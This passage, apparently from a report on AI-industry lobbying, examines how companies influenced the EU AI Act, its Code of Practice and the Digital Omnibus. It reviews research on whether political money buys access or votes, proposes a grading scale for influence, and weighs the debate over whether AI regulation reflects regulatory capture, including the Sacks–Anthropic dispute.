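How much lobbying seems to have weakened the Act depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Corporate Europe Observatory compares it with Parliament's version and concludes that companies "undermined" it, because most models are exempt from the broader risk duties and have only transparency and copyright duties. Only models trained with a very large amount of computing power have to meet higher standards, and the group said in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold. But the Act is much stricter than the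 Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable". That suggests the company could accept the compromise, even though the French government had failed to keep binding rules out of it.

Mistral had unusual access for a company with 22 employees. It met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after its founding, and President Macron invited its representatives to dinner. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, who was also invited, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce it the next. This is good evidence that the start-ups influenced Macron, although Polu did not say that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

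O's role gives more reason for suspicion than most of the American job moves. As minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation" of AI. A year later, he had a stake in Mistral and called the proposed rules counterproductive. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, yet his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. The group also calls him Mistral's main lobbyist, but it doesn't describe any specific forbidden contact with a former colleague. Writing a public letter may not count as forbidden contact, and he sat on an official AI committee at the government's invitation. Checking whether he broke the restrictions would require the authority's full opinion, the date he acquired the shares, and records of his contacts with ministers.

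He could also have changed his mind for other reasons. ChatGPT came out after he left office, and Parliament had not yet proposed duties for foundation models when he called for more regulation.

The governments also had their own reasons. TIME described France, Germany and Italy as eager to promote AI innovation, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha were among Europe's most prominent AI companies. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and the German government adopted the company's argument for regulating applications instead of models. Microsoft had made the same argument to the Commission in March 2023, so an investigator cannot tell from the wording which company persuaded the German government.

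In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. The companies' interests overlapped, but the accusation would need evidence that they were negotiating the deal or coordinating their lobbying in 2023.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act left many details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

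Developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had private workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. In the large meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, but that comparison leaves out the private workshops. It makes sense to consult developers because they know how their models work, but that does not justify hearing civil society groups so late.

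The clearest match between a company request and the Code's text concerns discrimination. The second draft required developers to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. The shared wording is strong evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but weaker evidence of why the experts drafting the Code agreed. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the experts argued that companies building products on a model should be responsible for uses that violate human rights. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept these risks off the mandatory list but instructed developers to look for other serious risks.

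The third draft also softened copyright duties. It no longer expected developers to check the legal status of datasets they got from others, only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about that status. Yet the final Code still generally expects outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, despite industry resistance to such testing, and Meta refused to sign the Code.

Because the Code is voluntary, companies could bargain by threatening not to sign. The US government added pressure in April 2025 with a letter opposing the draft. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting process. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes independent experts working in a process open to many groups.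 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that "AI stakeholders" had helped design the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a public management professor they consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Booking meetings gave the consultants little influence over the Code, but insiders said they also summarised comments for the drafters.

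### The Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The delay was part of a package of changes to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. The AI part of the package took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the start date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposal with companies' requests. The trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for a delay of at least 12 months after the technical standards were ready. They got fixed dates instead, so companies could have less than 12 months if the standards are very late. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act, but the EU refused.

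The Commission also proposed dropping the requirement that companies register a system in a public database when they decide for themselves that it is not high-risk. Dot Europe, a trade group for internet companies, had asked for this change. It would make such decisions harder for outsiders to check, so it deserves at least as much attention as the delay. An investigator should compare the proposal with the adopted law to see whether the change survived.

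The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) notes that seven of the eight changes in the comparison match industry positions. But the campaign groups chose which eight changes to examine, and most of those changes concern data protection. The list also omits requests that the Commission ignored, and CCIA said the proposals did not go far enough.

EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes* reported that the Commission attributed the delay to unfinished standards. This is plausible, since companies would otherwise have had to comply without agreed technical guidance. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) quoted an official who insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". Virkkunen denied yielding to American pressure and said she wanted to help European start-ups and small businesses. The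 law firm Kennedys agreed in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal left the main duties intact. But whatever the reason for the delay, people treated unfairly by a hiring system in 2027 will have less protection than the original Act promised.

Published meeting records also show whom companies approached once the proposal reached Parliament. By January 2026, Meta had met members of groups that the campaigners class as far right 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous term. Some of that increase probably comes from the wider duty to publish meetings, and these groups also won more seats in 2024. A better test of influence would compare the Omnibus votes of members who met Meta with those of party colleagues who did not.

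## Testing whether money changed the outcome

Even comparing members of Parliament who met Meta with colleagues who did not wouldn't settle whether the meetings had an effect, because Meta chose whom to meet. Almost every attempt to show that money changed a law has the same problem. Researchers have worked on it for decades in other industries and have found better evidence that money gets people meetings than that it changes votes.

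### Why money and votes go together

Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them. Public First backed Scott Wiener after he had written California's AI bills, so if he votes for AI regulation in Congress, that won't show that the group's money persuaded him. Donations and votes on AI would be closely correlated even if donations never changed a vote.

Companies' choice of bills can also make lobbying look less effective than it is, because they have most reason to fight a bill that would cost them a lot and might pass. Suppose that nobody lobbies against minor AI bills, and 5 percent of them pass. Companies do lobby against serious bills, which lowers the share that pass from 40 percent to 35 percent. Lobbying then stops one in eight of the serious bills that would have passed, but someone who compared the two groups would find that the bills companies fought were seven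 times as likely to pass as the minor ones.

Money can also have an effect before anyone spends it. Kalla and Broockman (2016) note in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that a legislator may favour a potential donor because she hopes for a first donation or wants to keep the money from going to her opponent. Comparing legislators who received money with those who did not would miss this effect. Kalla and Broockman compare this mistake to judging the role of guns in robbery only by the cases in which someone fired.

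### Donors and meetings

A randomised experiment removes the problem of prior agreement, because chance decides which politicians hear about the money. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, emailed 191 House offices to seek support for a bill to ban a chemical. The offices all belonged to one party, and none had already sponsored the bill. Each email requested a meeting with about a dozen of CREDO's local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted similar offices into sets of three and picked one in each set at random. The email to that office described the visitors as donors, while the other two emails described them as constituents.

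| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The second and third differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for members of Congress themselves is less certain, and there was no clear difference in whether the office offered any meeting. Describing the visitors as donors mainly got them a meeting with someone more senior. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because 12.5 percent is only eight offices out of 64, and 2.4 percent is three out of 127.

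The offices may have hoped for donations, or they may have assumed that donors knew or cared more about the subject. The experiment also provides little evidence about policy, because only nine more members sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and Congress never voted on it.

Donors may not get the same treatment elsewhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors had greater access. But city staff are legally required to answer such requests, and they probably think about campaign money less often than congressional staff do.

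Large AI companies such as OpenAI already meet members of Congress often, so a donation would probably get them little extra access. The experiment is more relevant to a small start-up or safety nonprofit that would otherwise meet a junior aide.

### Contributions and votes

Most of the older research compares votes in Congress with contributions from political action committees (PACs), which collect money from a company's managers or a union's members and give capped amounts to candidates. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) surveyed nearly 40 of these studies. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. The remaining quarter linked contributions to more support, which is far more than chance alone would produce, but many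 of the tests did not properly account for donors giving to politicians who already agreed with them.

Their own analysis used scores from 1978 to 1994 in which the US Chamber of Commerce rated each House member from 0 to 100 by how often the member voted its way. After a simple adjustment for party and district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs went with a score about two points higher, and an extra $50,000 from labour PACs went with a score about six points lower. The member's party made a difference of more than 30 points.

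The researchers then compared each member only with the same member in other years, to remove any lasting differences in ideology, and the effect of contributions disappeared. This is good evidence that PAC money doesn't routinely change votes, but a single changed vote could go unnoticed in a score covering 12 to 20 bills, and the score wouldn't reflect a clause that a member quietly dropped in committee.

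The title of their article comes from a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972: if contributions buy policy, why don't companies give far more? Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. The average PAC contribution to a candidate was $1,700, far below the limit of $10,000 per election cycle, and 40 percent of the Fortune 500 had no PAC at all. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most giving is a form of political participation, more like a gift to charity than an investment.

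Their explanation fits AI money less well, since nearly all of Leading the Future's early funds came in gifts of $12.5 million or more. Super PACs did not exist in 2003, and research on small, capped contributions can't show what a gift of that size buys. Still, very rich people may also give out of conviction.

### What investors think a friendly winner is worth

Another test uses share prices. If politicians repay the companies that fund them, a company's shares should rise when its candidate wins. But successful companies tend to back winners, so Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch looked at very close elections, where the result is almost random. They summarise their study, *Quid Pro Quo?*, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

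Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes an earlier version of the study that used 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. A narrow win by a company's candidate was associated with a statistically insignificant 0.05 percent gain in the company's share price. The researchers could rule out an average gain above 0.3 percent.

These percentages can still amount to a lot of money. The median company, which gave only $3,750 in an election cycle, was worth about $1 billion, so 0.05 percent would be $500,000. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.3 percent would be $3 billion. The study is therefore strong evidence against large average favours, but it can't rule out a gain that would be worthwhile for the biggest AI companies.

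Studying only close races also leaves out powerful committee chairs in safe seats. To check whether this mattered, the researchers used betting odds on 119 Senate races between 2004 and 2010, and again found no significant relationship between a candidate's chances and donors' share prices. Neither test covers lobbying, and nobody can run either on a developer whose shares are not publicly traded.

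By contrast, Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found that after close special elections, the gap between companies that had backed the winner and those that had backed the loser was 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their share value. Fewer other events affect share prices around special elections, which makes the result easier to interpret. But special elections are rare, so a few unusual races could skew the average. The study of almost 19,000 elections deserves more weight, though its average might hide a large effect in the few seats that matter most to an industry.

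Other researchers have studied how share prices moved when the rules on political money changed. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reports that decisions affecting hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving had no apparent effect on the value of the companies. By contrast, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* reports that when Congress tightened lobbying rules in 2007, shares in companies that lobbied heavily fell 0.7 percent over three days and 1.4 percent over 21 days. Investors may value lobbying more than donations, but the lobbying result comes from a single law, and other news in those three weeks could have affected the same companies.

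### Why the richer side often loses

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

An earlier paper from the same project, *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), helps to explain why. It drew on more than 300 interviews and information about more than 1,200 organisations. Business groups had more money overall, but the two sides of a given issue usually had fairly similar resources, because poorer citizen groups often joined forces with richer ones. If both sides spend effectively, their efforts can cancel out, and money won't predict the winner. The AI networks' spending for and against Alex Bores may have cancelled out in this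 way.

Well-funded lobbying can fail even without organised opponents, as it did in 2000, when nearly 100 well-connected groups tried to abolish a 3 percent federal phone tax dating from the Spanish-American War. Only two House members voted against them, but the Senate ran out of time. By the next session, the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone.

Baumgartner and colleagues found a strong bias towards existing policy. A company that opposes a new federal AI law gets what it wants if Congress does not act. Congress usually doesn't, so the company will tend to look successful whatever it spends. Supporters of preemption wanted a change and lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. An investigator should therefore compare a lobbyist's record with how often that side of an issue normally wins. Existing policy may also reflect earlier lobbying, which a study of recent changes would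 not count.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be odd if lobbying worked mainly by changing minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered an explanation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). A legislator cares about many subjects but has little time and few staff. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text or a count of likely votes reduces the time and staff she needs to work on one of them. She then does more about that subject without changing her opinions. This is the theory behind the term information subsidy.

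Interviews by Leech and colleagues fit this account. One organisation had sorted the whole House into 223 opponents, 131 supporters and 81 members with mixed views. It gave its figures to friendly legislative leaders, who then found out what the undecided members would need.

Studies of votes would miss most of this influence. Suppose a representative already favours outside audits, and a safety nonprofit drafts a workable audit clause for her. The draft doesn't change her vote, but without it she might have spent the month on housing. A developer could help a sceptical colleague write an amendment in the same way. An investigator should look for changes in what legislators worked on, such as the bills they sponsored, the amendments they offered and the questions they asked.

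### A small effect can pay

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how much lobbying changes a proposal's chances of passing. The study covers 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Kang tracked individual policies rather than whole bills because policies often move between bills. For example, a solar energy tax credit first appeared in an energy bill that failed, then passed as part of the bank bailout.

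Companies do not report what they spend on each policy. Kang therefore built a mathematical model in which coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy coalitions keep spending on a policy until another dollar would return only a dollar in expected gains. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. A coalition with no opposition would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points.

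Yet the average return on lobbying was 137 to 152 percent, because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. A 1.2-point change in the chance of winning $500 million is worth $6 million. These estimates rely on a model in which companies spend rationally, so the true return could be lower if they lobby partly out of habit or fear.

To apply the same reasoning to AI, suppose an audit law would cost a developer $1 billion. Lowering the law's chance of passing by half a percentage point would save the developer $5 million on average (0.005 × $1 billion), so the developer would break even if it spent $5 million on lobbying to achieve that. That is a little less than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together reported spending on all their federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

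Supporters of the law can do the same calculation. An evaluation company that expects the law to bring it $200 million in profit would break even on $1 million of lobbying if the lobbying raised the chance of passage by half a percentage point. A philanthropy could compare its spending with the harm it expects the law to prevent, though outsiders would find that estimate much harder to check.

Nobody could detect such a small effect in one bill. If the developer's lobbying lowers the chance of passage from 50 to 49.5 percent and the bill fails, the chance that the lobbying caused the failure is only about 1 percent (0.5 divided by 50.5). To detect that half-point drop by the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 157,000 bills with the lobbying and as many similar bills without it. If only 8.4 percent of bills would normally pass, as in Kang's data, it would still need about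 47,000 in each group.

Lobbying can therefore be profitable even if a study finds no effect on votes. But heavy spending is poor evidence of a large effect, because even a tiny effect can be worth the money.

### What a study of AI bills would need

None of these studies tested AI legislation, and neither did the research on AI hearings and public comments.

A better study would extend the clause-by-clause comparison used for SB 1047 to many states, using Kang's approach of matching text as it moves between bills. Comparing clauses would capture more kinds of change than comparing whether bills pass, and lobbying probably affects details such as reporting deadlines more than final votes. Even with 500 clauses that attracted lobbying and 500 similar ones that did not, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of around nine percentage points or more if about half the clauses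 would change anyway.

The researchers would also need something that changes the amount of lobbying without otherwise affecting the clause. An advocacy group could do this by randomly choosing which interested offices receive a technical briefing, then recording which of them offer amendments. Otherwise, researchers could look for outside events that have this effect, such as the senators' departures used in the revolving-door study.

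Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018) found that companies held back by contribution limits spent between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per election cycle. A researcher who counted only donations might conclude that a limit had reduced a company's influence when the company had shifted to lobbying.

Researchers can sometimes learn more from a single bill by comparing the companies that lobbied on it. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes an analysis of the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a major 2009 climate bill. Companies expecting to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. For an AI bill, researchers would have to estimate gains and losses separately for chipmakers, developers, auditors and customers, preferably from what each said before lobbying began.

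### Grading a single case

Most investigators have one bill and no statistical study. They can still say how far the evidence goes by using a scale like this one:

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A record that the company or donor spent money or took part while lawmakers were considering the bill | Public First's election spending before Lori Trahan proposed floor preemption |
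| Asked | A dated request for a specific result, made before the decision | CCIA's request for a veto in Connecticut |
| Matched | Dated versions of the text in which the requested change follows the request | The EU's removal of a high-risk category that OpenAI had opposed |
| Contributed | An account, email or draft indicating that the decision-maker used the request, or an unusual phrase or error copied from it | Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, which Wiener said the amendments took into account |
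| Decisive | Evidence of what the decision-maker planned beforehand, a change of plan after the request, and no other cause that would have been enough | A hypothetical clause that a sponsor had refused to change until one company's call, with no other pressure on her |

Each case should get the highest grade whose requirements it meets, even if a higher grade seems likely. The order of events matters most for the "matched" grade. If a committee had already proposed a change, as with the power to raise or lower SB 1047's computing threshold, the change should not be credited to a company's later request.

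"Decisive" is a hard grade to establish because lawmakers often have several reasons for a change. If a sponsor softens a penalty after hearing from a developer, a university and the governor, any one of them might have been enough. Her staff's notes could support a grade of "contributed" for all three without showing that she would have kept the original penalty if one of them had said nothing.

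The scale measures how much influence a person or organisation had, whether or not it came from money. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 may have worked because it was detailed and useful. To show that money mattered, an investigator would need evidence that the company's spending got the letter written or read, or that lawmakers ignored an equally good request from a poorer group. The same standard applies to a safety nonprofit whose donors pay for its lawyers.

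### Bills that nobody introduces

All these methods start with a bill, but money may have its greatest effect before a bill is written. A legislator who expects millions of dollars in attack ads might decide not to write an AI safety bill. Researchers would then have no votes or amendments to study, and the donors might not have to spend anything against her.

Kang notes in an article about the energy study that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the agenda. The Cato Institute's review of the book on 98 issues mentions a related finding that money did little to help groups win but did get them into the contest, and that issues that mattered to the poor were absent from Congress's agenda.

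Deterrence can also make lobbying look weaker than it is. If cautious legislators give up early, the bills that remain come from the most determined sponsors, who are the hardest to defeat.

Doug Calidas claims that lawmakers feared crypto-style spending, which is one reason to suspect that the threat of spending deterred AI legislation, though his AI safety group has an interest in saying so. Illinois and Connecticut enacted AI laws in 2026, after Leading the Future had raised tens of millions of dollars, so the threat did not stop state legislation. But those laws don't show how many other bills legislators dropped, or weakened before introducing them.

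To show that expected spending deterred a particular legislator from pursuing a bill, an investigator would need a draft or firm plan for the bill, evidence that the legislator abandoned it, and a private message or staff account from the time that gives the expected spending as the reason. Later explanations are less reliable because a legislator may prefer to say that she ran out of time, or may blame the industry for the failure of a bill that had no support anyway.

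Researchers could look for a wider pattern by comparing state legislators who planned to run for Congress, where the AI super PACs spend most heavily, with similar colleagues who did not. If those who planned to run introduced fewer AI safety bills after Leading the Future began raising money in 2025, but just as many on other subjects, deterrence would be a good explanation. Researchers could make a similar comparison among members of Congress to test whether Public First's money discouraged any of them from sponsoring preemption.

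## Judging whether influence distorts AI regulation

An investigator who says that influence distorted an AI law needs a standard for what the law should have been, and people who disagree about AI will choose different standards. Proof that a company's money changed the bill isn't enough, because the change could have been good. A developer might persuade a senator to drop a clause that no engineer could comply with, and the public might be better off.

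### From Stigler to a stricter test

Accounts of the modern theory of regulatory capture usually start with a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He reasoned, according to ProMarket (2021), that a small group of producers can organise to lobby, fund campaigns and offer jobs to departing officials, while consumers are poorly informed and unorganised.

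The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that improve health or safety on balance can still favour large companies. Big drug makers can afford the trials that American regulators require more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed after the 2010 financial reforms raised their costs. So if an AI law costs small developers more than large ones, the law has a drawback, but this doesn't prove that the large developers arranged it.

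Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, criticise scholars for that kind of inference. In 1992, for example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies had stopped asking for changes to a federal cotton dust standard once they complied with it. He presumed they liked how its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American rules could also explain why the standard survived.

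Private letters that seem to reveal capture are weak evidence of it. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, because he expected the commission to come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. An investigator should likewise treat a lobbyist's boast about an AI bill as an interested party's claim, not as proof of influence.

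New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition of capture that is stricter than Stigler's. Regulation must consistently or repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". One bad clause is therefore rarely enough to show capture. An investigator has to defend a view of the public interest, show that the rules moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately caused the move.

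Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter describes capture as a spectrum from weak to strong and suggests using the laws Congress has passed as the standard of public interest. That standard works well for an agency enforcing an existing law. For example, if California officials met developers and then routinely ignored incident reports that missed SB 53's deadline, they would be departing from the statute. But the standard doesn't help much when companies are lobbying over what the statute should say. An investigator should then choose another standard and state it before checking who won.

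### Persuasion, expertise and what experts fear

A developer might tell a senator that its engineers cannot diagnose a serious incident within 72 hours, and she might extend the bill's deadline to 15 days. If the claim is true, the developer has persuaded her with useful expertise. If the developer hid from her that its own policy requires a diagnosis within 24 hours, it has misled her into weakening the bill. A company can also represent its interests, for example by telling a senator how many people it employs in her state. Any of this is capture only if the resulting policy harms the public.

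Wei and colleagues define capture similarly. They conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to learn how companies might achieve it. The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

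These numbers reflect expert opinion. The researchers did not choose the experts at random or approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and they showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most. The study can't show how often agenda-setting happens or whether it works.

It is also old for this subject. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, and only four experts then called donations an important channel. One expert said that companies were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026.

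### The charge that industry money weakens AI safety law

People who say industry influence distorts AI regulation rely on four claims: the public needs stronger duties on frontier developers, companies and investors want weaker ones, the laws come out weaker than they otherwise would, and industry influence is the reason.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new duties are unnecessary because the general law of negligence, contract and fraud can handle new technology. He adds that special statutes tend to entrench the large companies best organised to shape them. If he is right, a company that defeats an AI safety bill may benefit the public. His argument is stronger for harms such as defamation, which a court can compensate, than for a catastrophe where the damage exceeds the developer's assets. The organisation that lets large companies shape statutes also lets them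 block good ones just as easily.

A charge that companies oppose AI regulation needs to name the company and the clause. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a forum post, says that every American frontier company opposes strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic support preemption even without an adequate federal law. This account of what companies want is too broad, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's audit law the next year.

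It is also hard to know what a law would have looked like without the companies' influence. Sponsors may put ambitious clauses in a first draft because they expect to trade some away, so comparing a final law with its first draft can exaggerate the industry's success. The cut in New York's fines is better evidence of weakening, because the legislature had already voted for the higher fines.

Causation is the hardest part to prove, since earlier research links money to meetings more clearly than to votes. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, draws its evidence from news coverage of major AI events. The researchers looked for 27 established patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it doesn't show that any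 policy would have been different without them. The paper also treats the argument that regulation stifles innovation as a way to rationalise capture, although some rules do stifle innovation.

The federal moratorium best fits the charge that influence distorts AI regulation in one respect, because it would have removed state protections without replacing them. But the Senate rejected it, so it is better evidence of what parts of the industry wanted than of what their spending could achieve.

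### The charge that safety advocates want to burden rivals

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how "bootleggers and Baptists" could support the same law. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. In AI regulation, the Baptists are researchers who fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger is a developer that can easily afford to comply.

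Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

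A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said he preferred one federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

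The exemption works well for small start-ups, but less well for a company that has just outgrown it. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and less than 0.01 percent for one earning $65 billion. This gives the larger company an advantage, though probably a small one compared with its advantage in paying for computing power. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

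Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have more reason to worry, because they can't recall a model after release if a regulator objects. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". The two sides therefore disagree about who should decide which capabilities are dangerous, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how that is settled.

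Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, saying that models would wait in long queues for approval under a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that license drivers). Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies, including itself, and help smaller competitors. Only Anthropic knows how sincerely it means this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, but that is weak evidence about one unusual company.

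The weakest part of Sacks's charge is the claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state AI regulation. The changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 would mostly have narrowed the bill, and few of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 were about frontier safety.

Anyone who accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" also assumes that it exaggerates the danger. If the danger is real, a good rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public, just as a ban on Sunday liquor sales could be wise even though bootleggers liked it. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, compares AI rules with food safety rules. Restaurant chains probably comply more easily than small restaurants, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison is better evidence of the value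 of safety rules than of their effect on competition.

A philanthropic foundation that sells no AI isn't part of the regulated industry, so its influence can't be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. It could still push a law away from the public interest by funding only experts who share its fears. An investigator can ask the same questions about the public interest and causation without calling the influence capture.

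### When a company wins a weaker duty

The influence of Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 meets the causal part of the capture test better than most cases do, but it is unclear whether the public lost anything when legislators dropped the proposed regulator. Dropping it helped the public if the agency would have written rigid rules too early, as Anthropic feared, but hurt the public if the agency would have learned faster than the companies.

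The letter is also evidence against Sacks's charge. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have had little reason to ask for a higher fine-tuning threshold, which would have exempted more of those rivals.

New York's lower fines are easier to call a weakening, but without a dated company request for them, the case does not meet the requirement to show that industry caused the change.

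### When a company supports a duty it already meets

SB 1047 would have required safety plans similar to those Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law to avoid new costs while forcing competitors to adopt the same practices. Supporting a requirement it already meets costs a company little, so its support is weak evidence that it is acting in the public interest.

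The duty can still be useful because it stops a company from quietly abandoning its plan when following it becomes expensive, and lets the state penalise false statements about the plan. Someone who thinks frontier AI is very dangerous might object that such a law is too weak and that politicians will treat it as enough.

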